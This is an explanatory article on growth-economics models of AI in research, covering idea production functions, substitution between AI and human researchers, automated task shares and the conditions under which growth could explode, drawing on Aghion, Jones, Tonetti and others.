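# AI as a substitute or a complement for human researchers in growth models of research

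## What does it mean for AI to substitute for or complement a researcher?

Growth economics studies why living standards rise over the long run. Its main explanation is better technology, which lets people produce more from the same labour and materials. Much of that technology comes from research, so economists use an equation to describe how an economy produces it, with researchers as the main input. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) worked out what happens to that equation when machines take over part of the research. Other economists and AI forecasters have since built on the paper to estimate how far AI could speed up science, engineering and the development of AI itself.

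Growth models' estimates of AI's effect range from a modest increase in growth to growth without limit. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat the relation between AI and human researchers. A substitute can do a person's work in their place, as a dishwasher does for someone washing dishes by hand, while a complement makes the person's work more valuable, as a good oven does for a baker. The models represent this relation with a few numbers, whose effects are hard to see without the equation that contains them.

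### How research becomes technology

Economists call that equation the idea production function. Its usual form goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

(rate of change of A) = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, the stock of useful ideas. In chipmaking, one could measure it by the number of transistors that fit on a chip. For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. On one version of that measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. R is research effort, meaning the people at work plus whatever AI adds to them. The constant δ only sets the scale, and is higher in fields where the same number of people make faster progress.

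The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how much faster progress goes when research effort grows. If a lab doubles its staff, it makes progress twice as fast when λ = 1, but only 1.41 times as fast when λ = 0.5, because some of the new researchers repeat their colleagues' work. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other so much that doubling their number more than doubles the rate of progress.

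Idea difficulty, β, determines whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones. At β = 0, a field that is twice as advanced makes discoveries that are twice as large, so a constant staff produces constant percentage growth. Between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but with diminishing effect. Above 1, they hinder new ones because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, an effect economists call fishing out.

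Dividing both sides by A turns the absolute change into a growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With β above 0, each advance lowers the percentage growth that the same research effort can deliver afterwards. Growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to cancel that drag. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel when λ g_R = β g_A, which gives the long-run result:

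g_A = λ g_R / β

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a survey of this literature, goes through the same steps and adds that the path is stable. Technological growth slows when technology is ahead of research effort, and when technology is behind, it catches up.

If research effort grows 4 per cent a year, λ is 1 and β is 2.5, technology grows 1.6 per cent a year in the long run. Halving λ would halve that rate. Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubles its research effort once, on top of its usual hiring, its technology therefore grows twice as fast at first, then gradually returns to its old growth rate. The country ends up with technology about 32 per cent better than it would have had (2^(1/2.5) = 1.32). Trammell and Korinek apply the same reasoning to AI assistance. A tool that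 gives researchers a single fixed boost puts the economy on a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate, whereas a tool that keeps improving at a steady exponential rate raises the growth rate.

The sign of β also determines what happens if research effort stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in the simple equation above, growth dies out if β is positive, continues at a constant rate if β is zero, and keeps accelerating if β is negative. They call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. AI that improves AI research can produce it even with a positive β, but only if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the drag from β.

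### Why β is positive

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It writes growth as the number of researchers times their research productivity, which amounts to setting λ = 1, so that research productivity equals δA^(−β). If β were zero, research productivity would stay flat as technology advanced, but it has fallen almost everywhere the paper looks. The regular doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chicago Booth's *Economy-Boosting Ideas Are Increasingly Hard to Find* reports from the same research that it took almost 24 times as many researchers to keep up the growth of corn and soybean yields, and almost 16 times as many to keep adding about two years to life expectancy each decade.

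Two growth rates give a rough estimate of β for chips. Research effort rose 18-fold over 1971–2014, or about 6.7 per cent a year, and chip density that doubles every two years grows at about 35 per cent a year. With λ = 1, the long-run formula gives β = g_R / g_A, or about 0.2.

That number is surprisingly small for the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, because chip density doubled more than twenty times over the period. Each doubling raised the research effort needed for the next by only about 15 per cent. The effect is much larger for the economy as a whole. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) redo the calculations with two other ways of converting research spending into researchers. They get a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the US economy, where A is total factor productivity (the output that the growth of labour and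 capital does not explain). At 2.5, each doubling of technology multiplies the research effort needed to keep up the same growth by more than five. Their estimates for corn range from 3.7 to 6.4. The pattern has exceptions, since one of their two measures for cotton gives a negative β.

The estimate of β depends on the field and on how A is measured, so a β estimated for corn should not be used for AI algorithms. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, warns that thin data, misspecified models and strong correlation between the measures of input and output can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

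The interpretation is also disputed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* sets out the same equation but rejects the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that research inputs and productivity have diverged, and that the depletion of easy discoveries or the growing burden of knowledge could explain this, but argues that the divergence alone can't show which cause is responsible. If part of the decline comes from how human institutions run research, a model that attributes all of it to β may wrongly apply that part to AI researchers. Still, a positive β is the sensible default, and most models of AI and research start from it.

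### The elasticity of substitution

So far R has been a single quantity, but with AI it combines human researchers, L, and AI research input, X. Economists can measure X in researcher-equivalents, so X = 1,000 means AI does the work of 1,000 researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

The textbook definition of the elasticity of substitution, σ, uses prices. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that gets the most research it can for its budget will raise its ratio of AI to researchers by σ per cent. In their appendix, Trammell and Korinek illustrate σ = 0 with left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels. A cyclist wants two wheels per frame, whatever wheels cost. When σ is infinite, buyers take whichever is cheaper.

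Economists call two inputs substitutes if their elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, and complements if it is below 1. Changes in spending shares show which case applies. As food became abundant, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, because food and other goods are poor substitutes. As factory goods became abundant, their share of spending rose, because they substitute well for handmade goods.

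The usual formula for combining two inputs with a fixed σ is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. With equal weights on people and AI:

R = [½ L^ρ + ½ X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ = 1, the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the Cobb–Douglas function R = L^½ X^½. We now hold human researchers at L = 1 and let AI grow.

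| AI research input X | R at σ = 2 | R at σ = 1 | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 31.6 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 2.000 |

A thousandfold rise in AI multiplies research effort by 266 if AI and human researchers are substitutes, by about 32 in the Cobb–Douglas case, and by less than 2 if they are complements. If they are complements, another thousandfold rise adds almost nothing, because human work has become the bottleneck.

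In the row for X = 2, the three columns differ by less than a tenth. With ordinary measurement error, someone who had watched AI input double could hardly tell whether growth would become explosive or AI would soon stop mattering. Forecasts apply a σ estimated over a small range to a very large one, and σ may not stay constant across the larger range.

The immediate factor change in growth equals the factor change in research effort R, raised to the power λ. With λ = 0.5, a thousandfold rise in AI immediately multiplies growth by about 16, 5.6 and 1.4 in the three cases, which is less than it multiplies research effort.

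### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

The table treats AI and researchers each as a single input. But research consists of many tasks, so the everyday question of whether AI is a substitute or a complement becomes two questions, which can have different answers.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, people can do any research task, and machines can do the automated ones. Within an automated task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so only their total number matters. A CES function with σ below 1 then combines the outputs of all the tasks, so a large output from one task does little to make up for a shortage in another. Aghion and colleagues call this a weak-link function because the least productive tasks limit total output.

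Suppose AI can do half the tasks in an AI lab alone, such as writing code, while the other half, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, need a person. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. Without AI, one researcher spreads her time over all the tasks and produces R = 1. With AI equivalent to one researcher, she hands over all the coding and R rises to 2, the same as if the lab had hired a second person. With AI equivalent to a thousand researchers, R rises only to just under 4, because code is abundant but she is already spending all her time on the tasks AI cannot do.

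So AI replaced her fully at coding, and at the level of the whole project it is a complement to her. The perfect substitution within tasks has disappeared from the totals. Algebraically, if AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and there is plenty of it, the model collapses into a single function of people and AI:

R = [α^(1−ρ) X^ρ + (1−α)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

That is a CES function like the one behind the table, and its elasticity is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When X rose from 1 to 1,000, the lab's research effort nearly doubled, from 2 to almost 4, as in the last column of the table.

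While AI is scarce, the lab leaves some of the coding to people, and an extra unit of AI is worth exactly as much as an extra researcher. This stops being true once each task that AI can do gets more AI than each remaining task gets human labour, which Trammell and Korinek call the automation condition. As a lab gets more AI, the AI could therefore change from a perfect substitute for researchers to a complement, even though the technology and the tasks stay the same.

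Much argument about AI and research confuses substitution within a task with substitution between tasks. A test in which an AI system writes code as well as an engineer is evidence about substitution within one task. It does not measure σ between tasks, which depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of good judgement about experiments. AI can also make researchers more productive while replacing them in some tasks. In the example, the researcher's work becomes more valuable because AI has taken over half of it.

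Whether σ between tasks lies below 1 is partly a matter of judgement. Intuitively, there is a good case that it does, because a project with a great deal of code and no sensible experiments does not get far. Aghion and colleagues add that with σ above 1, researchers are not a necessary input, and accumulating machines alone produces explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without new automation. They take this as one reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case. Trammell and Korinek object that economists habitually study only models in which growth stays roughly constant, as it has for the past century or two. They have a point, since an implausible-looking result is a weak reason to rule out an assumption when the question is whether that result could happen. The intuitive case for σ below 1 does not depend on the growth result.

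### The automated share, and whether it can reach 1

The fraction α in the example is the automated share, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do without a human. These models use it to represent autonomy, so tasks where AI only helps do not count. A value of α means little without the list of tasks, because it depends on how the work is divided. Suppose AI drafts nine-tenths of every program but a person must check each one. If "write a working program" is a single task, the automated share is still zero. If drafting and checking are separate tasks, the share is higher, and σ must also account for how well extra drafts make up for missing checks.

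Even with a sensible list of research tasks, the automated share α was above zero long before modern AI. Aghion and colleagues count typing, fetching papers from libraries, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes among the research tasks that have benefited from automation. The list can also grow. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the economy invents new tasks, which at first only people can do, as fast as old ones are automated, so the automated share stays constant even as automation continues. They consider this a more realistic picture of the past two centuries than a fixed list of tasks that are gradually automated. It is an open question whether research would follow the same pattern once AI can also learn the new tasks.

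Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that even then, slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in it. They also mention that AI may lack the research "taste" to do certain parts at all.

Trammell and Korinek credit the economist Jakub Growiec with the observation that, if tasks are complements, people and machines remain complements while automation is partial and become substitutes when it is complete. In the CES formula above, the term for human labour vanishes only at α = 1. At any lower value, it limits what AI can add, however small the share of tasks that only humans can do.

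For any model of AI and research, a reader can therefore ask what σ is and whether it refers to tasks or to people and machines as wholes, what α is and which list of tasks it is based on, and whether α can reach 1.

The last question alone can decide the outcome. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, with σ below 1, growth settles at a constant rate if machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, since α then approaches 1 but never reaches it. If α does reach 1 in research, so that AI performs every research task while people still produce all the goods, output becomes infinite in finite time, provided β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β for the US economy as a whole, 2.5 and 2.6, do not meet that condition, but their estimate for chip density, 0.2, does.

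## What happens when AI can do some research tasks but not all?

In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, research consists of many tasks, numbered continuously from 0 to 1. AI can do the tasks numbered up to α, the automated share. Because σ is below 1, a well-run lab works on every task, spreading its AI evenly over the automated tasks and its researchers evenly over the rest. With X units of AI and L researchers, each automated task gets X/α and each remaining task gets L/(1−α).

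The CES function combines those amounts into the lab's research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model to AI research and writes it as

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the previous section's formula for people and AI, with (σ−1)/σ in place of ρ. It holds while α is at most X/(L+X), which is Trammell and Korinek's automation condition in another form. When α is larger, the lab has too little AI for all the tasks AI can do, so it moves some researchers back to those tasks until every task gets the same amount of work. R is then L + X.

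Suppose σ = 0.5 and a lab has 100 researchers and AI equivalent to 900 more. Its research effort is about 123 if AI can do a tenth of the tasks, 360 if it can do half, and 1,000 if it can do nine-tenths. That last figure equals the lab's whole workforce, human and AI. Automating the remaining tenth would add nothing until the lab got more AI.

### The ceiling when AI is unlimited

In growth models the supply of machines keeps rising, because a richer economy builds more of them. So suppose that X grows without limit. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and X raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero. The AI term drops out of the formula and leaves

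R = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Once AI can do some research tasks, those tasks no longer cost the lab anything, but research goes only as fast as people can finish the others. However much AI the lab adds, research effort stays below the limit set by the tasks people still do.

The derivation assumes that researchers who lose their tasks to AI move to the remaining ones. If they can't or won't move, each human task keeps its original amount of labour, L, and the CES function gives a ceiling of L (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). This ceiling is lower by a factor of 1/(1−α), because the move would have multiplied the labour on each remaining task by that amount.

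The table gives the ceiling with researchers moving, as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

| Automated share α | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 |

If the researchers don't switch tasks, the values in the bottom row fall from 10,000 to 100 and from 720 to about 7. Real labs probably lie between these two cases. A programmer can learn to choose experiments, but it takes time, and she may never be as good at it as the people who already do it.

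The last few tasks matter most because the rise in the ceiling depends on the proportion of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over. At σ = 0.5, automating the first 1 per cent of tasks raises the ceiling by 2 per cent, while going from 98 to 99 per cent quadruples it, because that step removes half of the tasks people still do. Researchers then have twice as much time for each remaining task, which doubles research effort, and half as many slow tasks hold back the total, which doubles it again. When AI can do every task (α = 1), there is no ceiling.

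Getting near the high ceilings also takes an enormous amount of AI. At σ = 0.5, a lab gets to half its ceiling when it has (α/(1−α))² units of AI per researcher, which is 1 unit when AI can do half the tasks, 81 when it can do 90 per cent and about 9,800 when it can do 99 per cent. The lab with 100 researchers and AI worth 900 would get at most a tenfold increase from automating 99 per cent of its tasks, because R can't exceed L + X. The 10,000 in the table therefore applies only if automation is very broad and AI is nearly free.

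### Steady automation with steady growth

Suppose that AI takes over 90 per cent of research tasks and then takes over no more. With plentiful AI and σ = 0.5, research effort rises a hundredfold. Like any one-off increase in research effort, this speeds up growth for a while, after which growth returns to its old long-run rate. If λ is 1 and β is 2.5, as in Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, technology ends up about 6 times better than it would have been (100^(1/2.5)). With 99 per cent automation, it ends up about 40 times better.

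For automation to raise long-run growth when σ is below 1, it has to continue. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The human-only share then shrinks exponentially, and the ceiling rises at a rate of θ/(1−σ). Adding the growth in the number of researchers, g_L, and dividing by β as before gives the long-run growth rate:

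g_A = [θ/(1−σ) + g_L] / β

This rate is constant and higher than without automation. It stays positive even if the number of researchers never grows, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Matt Clancy explains the result in *What if we could automate invention?* by comparing research to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished. In his example, machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, which leaves people with a tenth of the original tasks after a century, and the human workforce grows by 0.7 per cent a year. The number of workers available for each task that people still do therefore grows by about 3 per cent a year, whether machines do 1 per cent of the tasks or 99 per cent. Until every task is automated, growth depends on how fast automation proceeds, not on how far it has gone.

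Clancy's class project corresponds to σ = 0, because extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage in another. With β = 2.5, technology would grow 1.2 per cent a year on his numbers, compared with 0.28 per cent without automation. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives 2.1 per cent. So even when people and machines remain complements, the value of σ has a large effect on growth.

The Baumol effect is the same mechanism in the economy as a whole. When productivity rises quickly in a sector, as in food, its products become cheap and take up a falling share of spending, while services whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with no automation and automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines levels off at about a third.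 Workers still earn the rest, even though machines do almost every task, because the machines' work has become so cheap.

Aghion and colleagues set θ as a constant from outside the model, and much of their result depends on this assumption. They acknowledge that economists don't know enough to say how quickly automation would proceed if research itself determined its pace. If better AI also automates tasks faster, growth could speed up without α ever reaching 1, and Tadepalli works out how fast the automation would have to be. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines how much weak links slow such an acceleration.

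### When does growth explode?

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which is a singularity in the strict sense, output becomes infinite by some finite date.

Automating all production of goods is enough for Type I. Output then equals technology, A, times the stock of machines, and it grows at a rate of g + sA − d, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that goes into new machines and d is the rate at which machines wear out. As A rises, each machine produces more output to invest in new machines, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

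Automating all research tasks while people still make all the goods has an even stronger effect. Human labour no longer appears in the idea production function, which becomes (rate of change of A) = X A^(1−β). Output rises in proportion to technology, and the economy invests part of it in more machines, which do more research. Aghion and colleagues first simplify this loop by replacing X with A, which gives (rate of change of A) = A^(2−β).

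At β = 0, if technology starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1−t). Technology doubles after half a unit of time, again after another quarter, then after an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit before t = 1. Technology also becomes infinite in finite time for any other β below 1, at t = 1/((1−β) A₀^(1−β)), where A₀ is the starting level of technology. At β = 1 the growth rate is constant, and above 1 it slows toward zero because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of machines grows. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity still occurs when they model machines separately, as long as β is below 1.

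With σ below 1, these explosions need complete automation, since any remaining human task brings back the ceiling. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, a singularity can happen while people still do some of the work. Write α_Y for the automated share in the production of goods and ε for the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. The condition is

[ε / (1−α_Y)] × [α / β] > 1

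The two brackets describe the two halves of the loop. A 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by ε/(1−α_Y) per cent, because the extra output funds more machines, which produce more output. A 1 per cent increase in machines raises the level of technology that research can reach by α/β per cent. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each round of the loop improves technology by a larger percentage than the last.

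For example, if ε is 1, machines do a third of the work in producing goods, and β is 2.5, the product is 0.6 times α, so even automating nearly all research doesn't lead to a singularity. If machines did 70 per cent of the work in producing goods, automating 90 per cent of research would lead to one. The estimates of β for the whole economy therefore rule out a singularity only if the automation of goods production lags behind that of research.

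The last step of the proof in the paper's 2019 version was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still stands. Charles Jones had long suspected that a cleaner argument existed, and he later published a shorter proof, obtained from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

In the fourth case, an AI improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds human ability. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let productivity explode only in the cognitive ones. If the economy can't do without physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI also does research that makes physical tasks ever more productive, and Aghion and colleagues point out that their equation for this assumes the AI can overcome every physical constraint.

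### Their objections to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues raise objections to their own scenarios. The simplest is that AI may never be able to do every essential task, in which case growth would be faster than today's but below the ceiling.

Even when automation is complete, research can run into limits of its own if β is 1 or more. It then matters why ideas get harder to find. If the cause is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, AI may not have the problem, since it can take in far more of the existing knowledge. If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI faces the same shortage as people do. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

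Another limit comes from tasks that are essential but hard to improve, even for machines. The fastest computer of 2016 performed about 10^11 times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and physics limits how efficient they can become. If a superintelligence made most tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on the others. Aghion and colleagues see the growth in computing as a warning, because it hasn't sped up economic growth. That is good evidence that very fast arithmetic can't make up for slow progress in other tasks. But arithmetic is a small part of research, and we can't tell from this comparison how many other tasks AI will take over.

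Their last objection concerns incentives. In a model in their appendix, each innovation replaces the one before it and requires one step that machines can do and one that needs people. As AI speeds up the machine step, new products are replaced sooner, so companies earn less from paying people to do the human step. In the extreme case, human research stops being profitable and growth tapers off. This seems the weakest of the objections, because it depends on how companies get paid for research. A government could fund the human step, and a company that owned successive innovations would lose less when one replaced another.

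### Breadth, quality and bottlenecks in a single field

Aghion and colleagues study a whole economy over the long run. One of them, Benjamin Jones, later used the same kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) to study how much faster a single field would progress if AI improved and the field's research budget stayed the same. In his version, the speedup depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks for their cost, and σ. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

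The share of the research budget that goes to machines, s, summarises much of this. If machines become 1 per cent more productive, progress speeds up by s per cent. US and OECD data put s at about a third, so that would be a third of a per cent. If the machines become infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the ceiling from before, with the budget share in place of the automated share. At s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 2.25. Even perfect machines would only slightly more than double the rate of progress, because people would still have to do the same tasks as today. If AI can do only half of what the machines in the budget do, and the rest is still telescopes, buildings and materials, infinitely good AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

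Jones then assumes that AI takes over some of the tasks that people do now. If it takes over a quarter of them and is infinitely good at those tasks, progress speeds up fourfold. If it takes over 90 per cent, progress speeds up 225-fold.

Automating every research task doesn't guarantee a large speedup. Suppose machines do half the tasks at a quarter of what people would cost, then take over the rest with the same cost advantage. Progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. If machines were barely cheaper than people, extending them to the remaining tasks on the same terms would barely speed up progress.

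Jones's benchmark for transformative AI is a tenfold increase in the rate of progress, roughly the acceleration of growth in the industrial revolution. At σ = 0.5, this is impossible until AI takes over about half of the tasks people currently do, however good it is. If AI takes over 60 per cent of tasks, machines have to become about 100 times more productive to reach the benchmark, and if it takes over 80 per cent, about 10 times.

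Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described in 2024. With σ at 0.5, millions of brilliant AI researchers would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks had to happen outside a computer. They might achieve this in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but they might have only a modest effect in particle physics or drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. The threshold depends heavily on σ. At σ = 2/3, the same formula puts it at about 30 per cent.

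Jones takes σ = 0.5 from a 2019 study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor did of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences between people who worked together, so the result may not apply to people and machines.

Jones also argues from experience that σ must be low. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, greatly improved one step in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

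Such examples are weaker evidence of a low σ than he suggests, because improving a task can also have little effect when the task is a small part of the work. Suppose that regression calculations make up 1 per cent of economic research. Even at σ = 1, where a large enough improvement in one task can raise progress without limit, making them a billion times faster would speed up economics by only 23 per cent. To distinguish a low σ from a small share of tasks, researchers would have to improve different tasks by known amounts and measure the effect on the whole project. Jones proposes including such experiments in the benchmarks that developers already use to test AI.

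His speed-ups are also only initial, and as long as β is above 0, they fade as the field advances and its ideas get harder to find. Progress in separate fields also has to combine into economy-wide growth, where the slowest fields again matter most. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, and it makes a tenfold acceleration of economic growth much harder to reach than a tenfold acceleration in one field. He adds that smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. If growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today, rather than about 15 times.

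## How slowly does growth speed up when some tasks stay human?

How long weak links hold back growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Aghion and colleagues assumed a constant rate. Charles Jones, one of those colleagues, and Christopher Tonetti estimated the rate from US history and then built a model in which research determines it. They call their paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed with each draft. The latest full version is from 29 March 2026. Charles Jones (2026) presented newer simulations on 1 May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk that shares its title with one of his essays.

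### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's accounting uses the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with σ set at 0.3. It adds separate productivities for people and machines at each task, and a company hands a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while people hardly get better at the same task. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

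They split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + s × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Here s is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital. The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus the rate of any improvement to all tasks at once.

In US private business, productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023, and s averaged 0.35. To find the other terms, Jones and Tonetti use the automation rate θ from the previous section, which they put at 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises labour's productivity by θ/(1−σ), or 2.4 per cent a year. Labour's productivity grew 2.3 per cent a year in total, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 per cent. To account for the 1.2 per cent growth, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than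 people.

The calculation assumes that companies tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. If the newly automated tasks took more labour than average, the gap between machines and people was even wider, so 3.6 points is a minimum.

The estimate of θ is the weakest part. Standard data don't record which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and compiles a report, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, the fraction of each task that machines had taken over. For all private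 business, the automated share α rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would still have improved at their historical pace, but only on the tasks they already did. Since tasks are complements, those tasks would have become so cheap that s would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 per cent. Machines' rapid improvement would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy, and at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened. If automation had stopped in 1987, car making would have lost at least 57 per cent of its later productivity growth, retail and software half, and computer making a fifth.

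The 87 per cent falls to 57 at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 at σ = 0.5. Weaker bottlenecks make automation more important because a higher σ increases the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. That leaves less for the baseline, so the machines must have improved faster to make up the total. At σ = 0.5 the baseline is −0.9 per cent a year, meaning that productivity would have shrunk without further automation. It is hard to believe that everything other than better machines made the US economy less productive for 73 years, so either σ is below 0.5 or θ is too high.

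If θ is only half of what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but their formula implies that the guaranteed loss would be at most a few per cent of productivity growth. ChatGPT's estimate of θ may be too high, because a list of tasks that existed in 1950 leaves out human work that has appeared since, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, but a language model may well mark bookkeeping as automated without counting the people who keep the software running. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

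The share of past growth due to automation also depends on what counts as automation. It is zero if only the switch from people to machines counts, and 87 per cent or more if all later improvements in the machines doing newly automated tasks count too. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the share at "around half".

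### Infinitely good machines at a fixed set of tasks

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The limit on GDP gains is the previous section's ceiling for researchers who can't switch tasks, with software's share of GDP in place of the automated share. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3.

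In their more speculative example, they assume that AI becomes infinitely good at half of all paid work, which makes up a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3 they report that GDP rises by 18 per cent (the formula gives 19). The gain is 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 238 per cent at σ = 0.75, so the conclusion that even perfect AI would do little for GDP holds only if σ is low.

It also assumes that half the workforce stops contributing. If the workers who lost their tasks moved to the remaining human ones and were just as good at them, labour on those tasks would double, and the same CES function would give a gain of about 48 per cent at σ = 0.3.

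The published version of Charles Jones's essay contains a similar calculation. Replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2 and would give 35 per cent at σ = 0.3.

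These examples leave out the spread of machines to new tasks, which is the main source of growth in the paper's own accounting. If software were free, people would probably use it for many things they now do by hand, and we can infer little about how many from software's current 2 per cent share.

### Making ideas out of GDP

The full model therefore lets automation spread. It keeps the usual idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3, but research effort R is now a fixed share of GDP instead of a number of researchers. Economists call this a "lab equipment" model. Labs spend their budgets on the same mix of machines and human work as the rest of the economy, so when machines take over a task in goods production, they also take it over in research, and the same automated share applies to both.

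New ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better. Machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, output rises, and the research budget rises with it, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Its strength depends on one number:

Φ = (λ/β) × [h + m × s/(1−s)]

A 1 per cent improvement in technology makes people h per cent better at their tasks and machines m per cent better. The bracketed term is the resulting percentage rise in output, including the effect of the extra machines that a richer economy builds. Multiplying it by λ/β, which converts extra output into better technology, gives Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as in the singularity condition of Aghion and colleagues. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth.

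With h = 0.5 and s settling at about 0.36, Φ depends on m, which Jones and Tonetti set in two ways. If machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in private business, m is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. If they improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, m is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

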